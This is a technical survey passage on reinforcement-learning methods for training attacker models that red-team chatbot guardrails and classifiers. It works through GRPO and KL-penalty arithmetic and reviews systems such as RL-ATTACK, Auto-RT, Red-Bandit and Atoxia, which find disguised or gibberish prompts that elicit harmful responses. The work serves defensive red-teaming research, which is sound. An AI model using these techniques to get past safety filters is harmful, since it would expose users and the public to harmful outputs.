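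*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which an attacker is trained against guardrails, the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In each round the attacker writes a group of 12 texts for each of four goals. The paper uses graded rewards, but suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and one text in a group succeeds. The group's mean reward is then $1/12 = 0.083$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1/12 \times 11/12} = 0.276$.

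| Text | Reward | Minus the mean | Divided by 0.276 | Divided by 0.376 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The success | 1 | 0.917 | 3.32 | 2.44 |
| Each of 11 failures | 0 | −0.083 | −0.30 | −0.22 |

The advantages sum to zero, so the success has as much weight as all the failures combined. In a group of 64, a single success would get an advantage of 7.9.

The last column shows the bank's version, which adds a floor of 0.1 to the deviation. With graded rewards, this prevents a tiny difference in score from producing a large advantage. If eleven texts score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the plain formula gives the twelfth an advantage of 3.32, the same as if it had been the only success, even though the difference may be noise in the judge's scoring. The floor reduces the advantage to 0.09.

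PPO's main benefit is that it can make several updates from the same batch of samples, but neither *DeepSeekMath* nor the bank's system used it. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so its ratios were still 1 when it computed the gradient, and Liu, Kemik and colleagues left the ratio out. Using each batch once is reasonable when new samples are easy to get. If queries to the target cost money, several clipped steps per batch would get more out of each one.

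### What the two divisions do

GRPO divides by the length of the text and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Neither division follows from the policy gradient, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that both change what the policy learns.

Suppose two texts, one 20 tokens long and the other 200, both fail with an advantage of −0.30. After division by length, each token of the short text gets −0.015 and each token of the long one −0.0015. Because long failures are penalised less per token, the policy drifts towards longer failed texts. Among successes, the bias favours short texts. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where all sequences have the same length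 and the division is harmless.

The proposed remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics with each method, its answers kept growing under GRPO after the reward had nearly levelled off, but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers to test questions much shorter. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two divisions, but the effect on length is the one expected from the arithmetic.

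Liu, Kemik and colleagues deliberately kept the division by length so that longer attacks wouldn't get more weight in the update. Removing the division does give longer attacks more weight, but so does the correct gradient, because a longer text involves more choices. The bias from dividing by length probably matters more in red teaming than in mathematics, because most attacks on a strong target fail and it is the failures that tend to grow longer. The bias disappears when all texts have the same length, as in Deng and colleagues' prompts of two or five tokens. Removing the division calls for a constant in its place or a lower learning rate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that the loss otherwise grows by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000.

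Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each goal counts. If a goal's success rate is $p$, the plain policy gradient increases $p$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes an earlier result that, with large groups, the divided version increases $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead. Its slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% therefore counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%.

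GRPO gives the most weight to prompts whose samples split evenly between success and failure, though dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards narrows the gap. In a group of eight, the sizes of the advantages add up to 8 for a 4–4 split and 5.3 for a 7–1 split. Without the division, the totals are 4 and 1.75. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that GRPO gives the most weight to nearly decided prompts and hardly any to contested ones.

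Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a bias, but it may be sensible in a search for failures, because a developer learns more from a first success against a difficult goal than from another success against an easy one. The drawback is that goals the attacker has almost mastered get the same extra weight.

Red-teamers have used both versions. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten attackers, each with its own style, using a variant of Dr. GRPO that only subtracts the group's mean reward. RLOO, an older relative, subtracts the mean reward of the other texts in the group, which gives the same result up to a constant factor. Among the many other variants, *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) names REINFORCE++, which estimates the advantages differently, SAPO, which replaces the sharp clipping limit with a gradual one, and GSPO, which works with whole texts.

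### The KL penalty

PPO's clipping restrains each update, but many small updates can still take the policy anywhere. The *KL penalty* charges for the total distance from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[R(z)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\right]$$

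The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every text, and it grows as the policy produces more texts that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Treat each probability $\pi(z)$ as a free variable, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that they sum to one, and set the derivative to zero:

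$$R(z) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(z)$ gives

$$\pi^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,\exp\!\big(R(z)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret RL with a KL penalty as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This explains why the text stays fluent. Two texts with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so the policy still prefers natural text to a jumble. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the top-scoring text or texts, however strange they are.

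The same formula limits the search. Suppose that one text has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference model writes the good one with probability $10^{-6}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, its probability grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, before division by $Z$, which brings it to only about 2%. Raising it further would add more to the KL penalty than to the expected reward. A policy that always wrote this text would incur a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 10^6 = 1.38$ for a reward of 1.

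The outcome is very sensitive to $\beta$. At 0.072 the text would make up 50% of the output, and at 0.05 more than 99%. As a rule of thumb, a text with reward 1 can make up most of the output only if its reference probability is above $e^{-1/\beta}$. That threshold is 1 in 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ for 0.02, the value in the bank's system. A sequence of five tokens drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary has a probability of $3 \times 10^{-24}$, so a string with that reference probability would stay below 2% even at $\beta = 0.02$. These figures describe the best possible policy, which training may never reach, since a policy that writes a text once in a million attempts may never sample it.

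Two common practices loosen the limit: dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, and moving the reference model. With large groups, the division in effect replaces the success rate $p$ in the objective with $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises from 0 to 3.14 as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. Certain success in the example would then add 3.14 to the objective and incur a penalty of 1.38, so the best policy would always write the text. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference model to the current policy in every round. Each reset allows another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, and after two rounds the text in the example would have a probability of 99.8%.

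The best strength for the penalty depends on the goal of the search. Developers who train chatbots use it to stay near texts on which the reward model is accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this reason no longer applies when a fixed rule checks the answers, and that dropping the penalty then saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs. Ziakas and colleagues also left it out, for efficiency. In a black-box search, the penalty is usually worth keeping if the judge is a model that strange text could fool, or if the attacks should resemble what people write. It should be weak or absent if the goal is to find out whether strange text fools the model, as in the audits that found high-scoring gibberish.

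In the mathematics training reported in *PrAg-PO* (2026), GRPO with $\beta = 0.04$ took longer to collapse but ended with much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, because the policy stayed too close to where it started. The penalty also does not reliably preserve variety. It is large when the policy produces texts that the reference model would rarely write, but increases very little when the policy abandons texts that the reference model would often write. For example, a policy that always produces a single text with a reference probability of 10% incurs a penalty of only 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$. *ARMOR* (2026) observed this narrowing under ordinary penalties. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only pushes against collapse, and proposes an objective that makes each text's probability proportional to its reward.

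A small divergence also doesn't mean that the text is sensible. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to an idealised predictive model. In a new situation, such a model still gives some probability to simple behaviour it has never seen, which the policy can exploit. For example, once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, so repeating it adds almost nothing to the KL divergence.

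### Soft Q-learning

Early work on prompt search often started from a policy that had never learned the task. Ranzato and colleagues had found that policy gradients work poorly from such a start. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) adapted soft Q-learning to text as an alternative, and Deng and colleagues used it to search for prompts.

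Ordinary Q-learning trains a network to predict $q(s, a)$, the reward to expect after picking token $a$ in state $s$, and then picks the token with the highest prediction. This is slow and unstable for text because each update corrects the prediction for only one of tens of thousands of tokens, and at every step before the last, it corrects that prediction toward another of the network's predictions.

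The soft version adds a bonus for entropy, which amounts to a KL penalty with a reference model that gives every token the same probability. With rewards scaled so that $\beta = 1$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp q^*(s, a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp q^*(s, a')} = \exp\big(q^*(s,a) - v^*(s)\big), \qquad v^*(s) = \log\sum_{a'}\exp q^*(s, a')$$

A language model already uses this softmax to turn logits into probabilities. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the model's logits as Q-values, which gives them the value $v$ without a separate critic.

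Multiplying the probabilities along a text gives a condition that the best policy meets for every text $z$:

$$R(z) - \log\pi^*(z) = v^*(s_1)$$

In the three-token example, where b scores 1 and the others 0, the best logits are 0, 1 and 0, which give a $v^*$ of 1.55 and a probability of 58% for b. The left side is $1 + 0.55$ for b and $0 + 1.55$ for a or c, so it equals $v^*$ in each case. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, starting from every position in the text, so the final reward reaches each position directly.

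The condition holds for all texts, whatever their source, so Guo and colleagues could train their model first on existing texts and later on a mix of these and its own. They used the method to generate attacks on classifiers and to produce prompts that steer a language model towards a topic, and it did better than earlier reinforcement-learning methods on both tasks.

Deng and colleagues used only texts from the current policy, and there the method is closer to a policy gradient than its name suggests. Differentiating the squared difference, with $v$ held fixed, gives the update

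$$\big(R(z) - \log\pi_\theta(z) - v(s_1)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)$$

This is REINFORCE with $v$ as the baseline and a bonus for improbable texts. Deng and colleagues report in a footnote that soft Q-learning often beat common policy-gradient methods in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures, so the size of the gain is unclear. The uniform reference distribution gives no extra weight to fluent language, which fits their finding that the best prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish.

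Later red-teaming systems mostly use GRPO or something similar, and usually start from a language model that can already write plausible attacks. Starting from such a model removes much of the original reason for using soft Q-learning. Soft Q-learning is still attractive when queries are expensive, because it can learn from old texts, and a fixed target's score for a text remains valid after the policy changes. Do and colleagues recently revived the idea for mathematics and programming. Their method trains $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to match each text's advantage, and they report better results than existing methods. They prove that its gradient equals that of the KL-penalised objective on the policy's own samples, but they have no general guarantee that an update on other samples improves the policy.

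## The text generator and the size of its choices

Most update rules can make a good text more probable only after the policy has generated it, so the text generator's design determines much of what a search can find.

Suppose that a text is one token long, that one token earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and that the policy starts with every token equally likely. The policy learns nothing until it samples the rewarded token. If the vocabulary has 100 tokens, it has a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 64 samples. With 1,000 tokens the chance is 6%, and with GPT-2's 50,257 it is 0.13%.

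Even a searcher who knew the exact gradient would make slow progress. With a softmax, the average push on the logit $\ell_a$ of token $a$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(R(a) - J\big)$$

where $J$ is the policy's average reward. The push is proportional to the probability that the token already has. With equally small steps, raising the good token to 50% takes about 26,000 times as long with GPT-2's vocabulary as with a vocabulary of three tokens.

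Ordinary training on examples doesn't have this problem, because each example contains the right token and the update raises its probability, however low it was. Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) likewise point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation* that training on examples in effect scores every token at once, while reinforcement learning scores only the tokens it samples.

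Modern searches rarely start with all tokens equally likely. A pretrained language model assigns most of the probability to a few plausible tokens in each context, so the size of the vocabulary matters less than how highly the model ranks the useful tokens. The risk is that the policy keeps sampling tokens that already have high probability and rarely tries useful ones ranked lower.

### Learning, or sharpening old preferences?

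Researchers in machine translation argued about this risk several years before anyone trained red-teaming models at scale. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation system. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens earned 1, and all others earned 0. REINFORCE made the correct token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved in a million steps, which they estimated to be roughly the length of a real training run.

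In Choshen and colleagues' real German–English translation system, the correct token ranked fourth or lower in about half of the cases where the system's first choice was wrong. Reinforcement learning still raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. But the score rose to 30.72 when they gave every translation the same reward, so the reward seemed to have contributed almost nothing.

A constant reward should change nothing on average, but only over very many samples. Without a baseline, a constant positive reward raises the probability of every sampled token. Training draws only a few samples per context, nearly all of them tokens that were already probable, and the rare tokens that would cancel their gains are mostly never drawn. The distribution becomes more peaked, and earlier work had shown that this alone can improve the output of text generators.

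Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the experiment had left the reward little to teach. They found small gains too, of about half a point, when they trained a system further on the kind of text it already knew. When they moved a system to a new kind of text, the reward made a large difference:

| Training on the new kind of text | BLEU |
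|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, same reward for everything | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, real reward | 22.62 |
| The same, minus an average-reward baseline | 24.53 |
| Comparing five translations of each sentence | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on correct translations | 29.38 |

They also found that correct tokens could climb from low ranks, especially at a higher *temperature*, a setting that flattens the probabilities before sampling. But more exploration didn't always improve the score. On the new kind of text, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 lowered the score from 22.62 to 21.58, while reducing it to 0.8 raised the score to 23.82.

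The reply disproves the claim that rewards don't matter, but not the narrower claim that training works only if the model already produces some good translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that all of their methods would fail from a random start, because no sampled translation would receive any reward. A black-box search has the same limit, because the generator must already write useful texts often enough for sampling to find some.

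Yehudai and colleagues, including three of the 2019 paper's four authors, then tested the effect of vocabulary size directly. They trained systems to translate into English, some with a normal output vocabulary of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens and others with a vocabulary of 1,000, and applied reinforcement learning to both kinds.

| Translating from | Normal vocabulary, before → after | Gain | 1,000 tokens, before → after | Gain |
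|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 → 25.67 | 0.60 | 21.83 → 23.23 | 1.40 |
| Czech | 15.16 → 15.33 | 0.17 | 13.79 → 14.62 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 16.67 → 16.90 | 0.23 | 14.63 → 15.73 | 1.10 |
| Turkish | 12.76 → 12.98 | 0.22 | 10.37 → 11.96 | 1.59 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores more with the small vocabulary in every language, but the final scores were still lower because the small vocabulary had hurt the ordinary training that came first. A weaker system also has more room to improve, so the vocabulary may not fully explain the larger gains.

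Their other approach kept the full vocabulary but shared learning between similar tokens. The last layer of a language model holds a list of numbers for each token. If the lists for "big" and "large" are similar, a reward for one also raises the probability of the other. Yehudai and colleagues copied these lists from BERT and froze them during training, which raised the final scores by 1.5 points on average, though ordinary training benefited from the change too. The number of choices the policy has to learn about separately is therefore what matters, and designers have found several ways to reduce it.

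### A short list for each position

The simplest generator is a table of probabilities. Diao and colleagues used one in 2022 to write prompts for classification tasks, with a row for each position in the prompt and a column for each candidate. With ten positions and 100 candidates, it has only 1,000 numbers to learn but can produce $10^{20}$ different prompts. One round of training works like this:

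1. The program draws several prompts, picking the candidate for each position independently from that position's row.
2. It puts each prompt in front of the same labelled sentences, sends them to the target and computes a loss, a number that is higher when the target's answers are worse.
3. It subtracts the average loss from the loss of each prompt.
4. It shifts every row towards the candidates that appeared in prompts with below-average losses.
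5. It corrects each row so that no entry is negative and the entries sum to one.

The candidates come from the task's own training sentences. For each pair of neighbouring words, the program computes how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(xy)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

It cuts the sentence wherever this number falls below a threshold and keeps the pieces that occur often enough, so a candidate can be a whole phrase.

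Diao and colleagues kept only 50 to 200 candidates, because training with longer lists was unstable and sometimes diverged. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that the table stores probabilities directly, and the derivative of $\log p$ is $1/p$. If all candidates start out equally likely, this derivative is 100 for a list of 100 but 50,257 for GPT-2's whole vocabulary, so a single sample that happened to score well could change the table enormously. A softmax over logits avoids the problem because the corresponding derivative never exceeds 1.

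The table can't produce words that aren't on the list. It also chooses the word in each position independently of the others. Suppose the prompts "a b" and "c d" work, but "a d" and "c b" don't. A table that gives each of these words a 50% probability in its position produces a working prompt only half the time, and it can improve only by making one of the two working prompts less likely. This reduces variety and may slow the search, but the table can still represent any single best prompt made from its candidates.

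### A small trained layer inside a frozen model

Deng and colleagues kept the whole vocabulary in their 2022 search for prompts but trained very few parameters. They froze a compact version of GPT-2 and inserted a small network just before its last layer. The frozen model turns the prompt so far into a list of numbers, the small network changes this list, and the model's original last layer converts the result into token probabilities. Each choice can therefore depend on the tokens before it, which the table doesn't allow. After training, they built the final prompt by taking the most probable token at each step, then discarded the small network.

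This design makes the search easier without excluding any sequence of tokens. The last layer is frozen, as in the translation experiments with BERT's lists, so the probabilities of tokens with similar lists rise and fall together. The prompts were also only two or five tokens long.

The rewards were hard to learn from. Besides standardising them for each input, Deng and colleagues gave extra credit for correct answers, because a reward based only on the probability of the right label can favour prompts that push the target towards one label for every input. For an input with the correct label $c$, they computed

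$$\text{Gap} = P(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c')$$

which is positive if the target answers correctly and negative otherwise. The reward is $\lambda_2 \cdot \text{Gap}$ for a correct answer and $\lambda_1 \cdot \text{Gap}$ for a wrong one, with a large $\lambda_2$.

The gap is zero at the point where the answer becomes correct, so the reward rises more steeply from there but does not jump, although Deng and colleagues describe a sudden increase. The ratio of the two constants also affects which prompts score highest. Suppose that half the test sentences are positive and half negative, and that a useless prompt makes the target 99% sure that every sentence is positive. The gap is then 0.98 for the positive sentences and −0.98 for the negative ones. If $\lambda_2$ is 10 and $\lambda_1$ is 1, the useless prompt's average reward is 4.41, which is higher than the 4.0 for a prompt that gets every sentence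 right with 70% confidence. If $\lambda_2$ is 1.1 and $\lambda_1$ is still 1, the useless prompt averages 0.05 and the good one 0.44.

In tests with 16 examples per class, the five-token prompts did better than prompts written by people on every dataset in the main comparison. Training all of the target's parameters, which requires full access to it, did better than the five-token prompts on two of these datasets and on additional tasks with many classes.

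The best prompts were often ungrammatical, but they still worked well on language models other than the one used in the search. Deng and colleagues suggest that different models share some structure that doesn't follow human language. A search on a cheap open model may therefore yield prompts that are useful on an expensive closed one. Restricting a generator to fluent text excludes some of the best prompts.

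### Changing a few tokens in an existing text

An attacker who must keep most of a text unchanged has fewer choices. In Chen and colleagues' RL-ATTACK, the generator is BERT, which was pretrained to fill in missing words. It reads the whole text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each chosen position. Training changes only about 0.6 million of the generator's 109.5 million parameters, in a small layer near the output.

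During training, the program picks positions at random so the generator learns to find good replacements anywhere. When it attacks, it first removes tokens one at a time and measures how much the target's confidence in the correct label falls. Then, for each of the most influential positions, it tries the generator's 40 most probable replacements in turn and keeps those that lower the confidence most. It stops when the label changes or the queries run out.

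With three positions and 40 candidates for each, this means trying at most 120 replacements instead of 64,000 combinations. However, the program can miss a combination whose parts have no effect on their own. It also can't reorder a sentence or express a request in a completely different way.

Most of the drop in the classifier's accuracy came from limiting substitutions to a few influential positions and plausible tokens, rather than from training. On SNLI, the untrained BERT with the same substitution procedure reduced accuracy to 5.73%, and training lowered it to 2.03%. On two versions of MNLI, a similar collection of sentence pairs, training lowered accuracy from 3.0% to 0.9% and from 2.1% to 0.8%.

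Staying close to the original text worked better against some chatbots than others. Chen and colleagues compared their attack, RL-ATTACK, with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the whole prompt. RL-ATTACK's prompts scored 0.96 to 0.99 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means the same meaning, and PAIR's scored 0.44 to 0.60. RL-ATTACK was more effective in four of six comparisons. But Llama Guard classified 92.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's responses to RL-ATTACK as safe, compared with 77.6% for PAIR, so small edits may not be enough for some newer models.

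Changing the number of edited tokens during training made no consistent difference. Chen and colleagues tried 99 combinations of settings, with three, five or ten edits, and none was clearly best. Their validation set of 50 prompts was too small to rank the attackers reliably. Four attackers with the same validation result left between 2% and 22% of responses safe on the evaluation prompts.

### Masking unlikely tokens

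A generator that writes freely can also choose from a short list of tokens, if the list changes with the context. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) used such lists in NLPO, a version of PPO. They trained all the parameters of a language model and used a second copy, which they updated only occasionally, to decide which tokens the policy could sample.

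The copy ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the first three stay and the last one gets a probability of zero. The set may contain a single token when the next word is nearly certain, or hundreds when many words would fit.

Unlike the KL penalty, the mask forbids unlikely tokens outright, and it reflects what the policy has learned since reinforcement learning began. It can also make mistakes persist, because the policy can't sample a token outside the list and so can't be rewarded for it. Such a token returns only if training on other tokens happens to raise its probability. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that the mask removes the wrong tokens if the starting model has learned little about the task.

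The measured benefit was small. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, a classifier gave NLPO's texts an average score of 0.611 and PPO's 0.602, and the texts were about equally fluent. Stricter masks scored lower than no mask, with 0.588 at a threshold of 50% and 0.579 at 10%. But across seven tasks, NLPO beat PPO on automatic measures when both started from a model trained on examples.

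This first stage often mattered more than the choice between the two algorithms. Three of the seven tasks needed it, including writing a sentence that contains a given set of words. Without it, models on some tasks learned to repeat parts of the input.

### Starting from good examples

Training on examples before reinforcement learning keeps every token available but moves the useful ones up the ranking, so they are more likely to be sampled. Hao and colleagues did this for image prompts in 2022, using a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, all trainable. They collected 90,000 prompts that people had polished for image generators, then made four versions of each to stand in for the plain request it might have started from. One contained only the main description, and another added some of the style words. A language model wrote the other two, one by rephrasing the description and one by rephrasing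 the whole prompt. Pairing each version with its polished prompt gave 360,000 pairs for the first stage of training.

They ended this stage a little early because a model that copies its examples too closely gives almost no probability to anything else, which leaves reinforcement learning little to explore. During reinforcement learning, the program generated eight deliberately different prompts for each request and picked one at random for the update.

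The first stage produced most of the gain in attractiveness on real users' requests, but reinforcement learning added more where the examples were less relevant. The table shows how much each version improved the combined reward over the original text.

| Original text | After examples only | After reinforcement learning | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main description with some style words | 0.16 | 0.17 | 6% |
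| Real users' requests | 0.29 | 0.36 | 24% |
| Main description, rephrased | 0.44 | 0.63 | 43% |
| Ordinary image captions | 0.28 | 0.48 | 71% |

This fits the translation results, where the reward mattered most when the system had to deal with an unfamiliar kind of text.

Fine-tuning leaves the whole vocabulary available, but in practice the search can stay close to the examples. The prompts that Hao and colleagues show mostly repeat the user's request and add familiar style words such as "digital painting" and "sharp focus".

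In *MultiPrompter*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2023) argued that a single generator settles too early because the space of long prompts is large. They had several generators write each prompt in turn, each continuing where the previous one stopped. On image captions, their method earned a combined reward of 0.76, compared with 0.28 for Hao and colleagues' method. Three generators gave the best result, as more than three were harder to coordinate.

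Kim and colleagues overestimate the benefit of dividing the prompt among several generators. They count three generators writing 25 tokens each as three searches over texts of 25 tokens, instead of one search over texts of 75. But the generators earn a single reward for the whole prompt, so the best middle part still depends on the beginning and the end. Their own test confirms this, since the reward fell to 0.39 when the critic no longer took the next generator's text into account. The generators also wrote longer prompts, averaging 69 tokens against 57, and Hao and colleagues had found that very long prompts sometimes produce attractive images that misrepresent the request.

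The first stage has since become less necessary for red teaming because larger language models can already write plausible attacks. Some newer generators also use tools and query the target while they write.

### Choosing a strategy instead of a token

A generator can also learn a general approach and leave the wording to a model that doesn't need training. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides its attacker into two language models with seven billion parameters each. One writes a strategy, a general description of how to disguise a request, and the other applies it to a particular harmful request. PPO trains only the strategy writer.

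The strategy writer still produces text token by token, but it doesn't have to learn the wording of each attack, and one good strategy can work for many requests. However, two wordings of the same attack often earn similar rewards, whereas two strategies may have little in common, so finding one good strategy gives less guidance about where to search next. Liu, Zhou and colleagues point out that this makes successes even rarer than in a search for attacks on a single goal. The fixed model also limits the attacker, because training can't reward a strategy that this model can't carry out.

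To avoid wasting queries, their program checks each attempt before sending it to the target. It ends the attempt with a penalty if the strategy is too similar to earlier ones or if the rewritten request no longer has the original goal. The 2026 version of *Auto-RT* calls a similar step "dynamic strategy pruning".

The 2025 version reports tests on 16 open models, most of them released in 2023 or 2024, with different requests for training and testing. The full method had a higher attack success rate than plain reinforcement learning on 15 of the models. Its lead ranged from 0.4 percentage points on Llama 3 8B (15.0% against 14.6%) to 42 points on the smaller Gemma 2 model (48.2% against 6.2%).

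Both methods searched for strategies, so these results can't show whether searching for strategies works better than searching for tokens. Across the ten models in a more detailed comparison, the early checks alone raised the average success rate from 18.1% to 20.7%. The full method reached 36.0%, mostly because of an extra source of reward. All these rates are averages over the 100 strategies that did best on the test requests, out of as many as 9,000, so they don't describe how well a typical strategy did.

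Ziakas and colleagues narrowed the choice much further in Red-Bandit. Their ten attackers share one frozen language model, and each writes in its own style, such as slang or role play. Each style has a LoRA adapter, a set of small trainable matrices added to the model's frozen ones, so adding a style means training only one more adapter. During training, a safety classifier rewards the attacker for writing an unsafe prompt, so the target isn't involved.

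The search on the target itself is then a choice among ten styles, which is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. One of their two methods picks the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The other, called UCB, picks the style with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

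where $\bar{X}_i$ is the success rate of style $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $t$ is the total number of attempts, and $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose that, after 20 attempts, role play has worked six times out of ten and slang has failed twice. Role play gets $0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37$ and slang gets $0 + 1.73 = 1.73$, so the program tries slang again, because two failures are weak evidence.

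An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B separated the effect of training from the effect of choosing styles. Each figure is the share of requests for which a single attempt succeeded.

| | Random style | Style chosen by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained attackers | 55.8% | 58.7% |

Choosing the style helped the untrained attacker almost as much as training did, but it added only about three points after training. Allowing several attempts per request helped much more. On GPT-4o, released in 2024, the UCB version succeeded on 29.8% of requests in one attempt and on 93.3% in up to ten. These tests counted any response without typical refusal phrases as a success, even if it was harmless or useless.

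A search over ten named styles also produces results that people can read. Ziakas and colleagues propose using the bandit's choices to diagnose which styles a model is most vulnerable to, but in their data the diagnosis can depend on how the bandit chooses. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the mostly greedy method used uncommon dialects in 71% of its attempts, while UCB used them in only 10% and used historical scenarios most often, in 35%. On GPT-4o, the greedy method mainly used slang, and UCB again used historical scenarios most often. A greedy search can stay with whichever style happens to succeed early, so a developer would need to try every style many times before treating the most frequent one as the model's main weakness.

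## Turning the target's output into a reward, and how rewards mislead

The search can only try texts that the generator can produce, and the reward determines which of these the generator learns to repeat. An uninformative reward slows learning. A reward that measures the wrong thing is worse, because the generator gets steadily better at the wrong task.

### From probabilities to a bare yes or no

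Rewards differ in how much access to the target they need, how much they vary by chance, and whether a near miss scores higher than a clear failure. This table lists them from most to least informative.

| Feedback | What the searcher must see | Sources of noise | What a near miss changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a label | The classifier's probabilities | Almost none | The probability |
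| Log-probability of a chosen answer | The target's probability for each token of that answer | Almost none | The log-probability |
| A classifier's score of the response | The response | Random responses, classifier errors | The score, if the response differs |
| A language model's graded judgement | The response | Random responses, judge errors | The grade, if the response differs |
| A programmatic check | The response, or the action it led to | Random responses | Usually nothing |
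| A bare yes or no | Only whether the attempt worked | Random responses | Nothing |

A classifier's probability for a label is the easiest of these outputs to learn from. The same text always gets the same probability, and a change to the text can shift the probability even when the top label stays the same. Deng and colleagues found that prompts that always favoured one label scored well, so the reward formula still needs care.

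A chatbot has no labels, but it does assign a probability to every possible answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atoxia*, used this to test whether a chatbot could give a particular harmful answer $y^*$. Their attacker reads $y^*$ and writes a question $x$ together with some opening words $u$ for the reply. The reward is

$$R = \log \pi_{\text{target}}(y^* \mid x, u)$$

A program computes the reward by running the target once over the chosen answer $y^*$ and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The target doesn't generate any text, so the reward has no sampling noise. The reward can also show progress long before an attack works. Suppose that $y^*$ has 20 tokens and the target gives each a probability of 0.1. The target would write $y^*$ on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, and the reward is −46. If a better question raises each probability to 0.2, the reward rises to −32,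 although $y^*$ is still far too rare to turn up in a sample.

Few companies let customers see the probability a model assigns to text the customer supplies. Du and colleagues call this access "gray-box". They trained against open models, then tried the resulting attacks on closed ones such as GPT-4o.

Making one exact wording more probable also doesn't guarantee a harmful response. With GPT-4o as judge, training raised the success rate of single attempts on Llama 3 8B from 17.0% to 41.5% on one set of test answers. On the same set, it lowered the rate on Mistral 7B from 42.2% to 28.6%. On a second set, Mistral's rate rose from 43.3% to 62.5%. Du and colleagues don't explain the drop. One possible reason is that an attacker can raise the reward by copying parts of $y^*$ into the opening words, because language models tend to repeat what they have just read.

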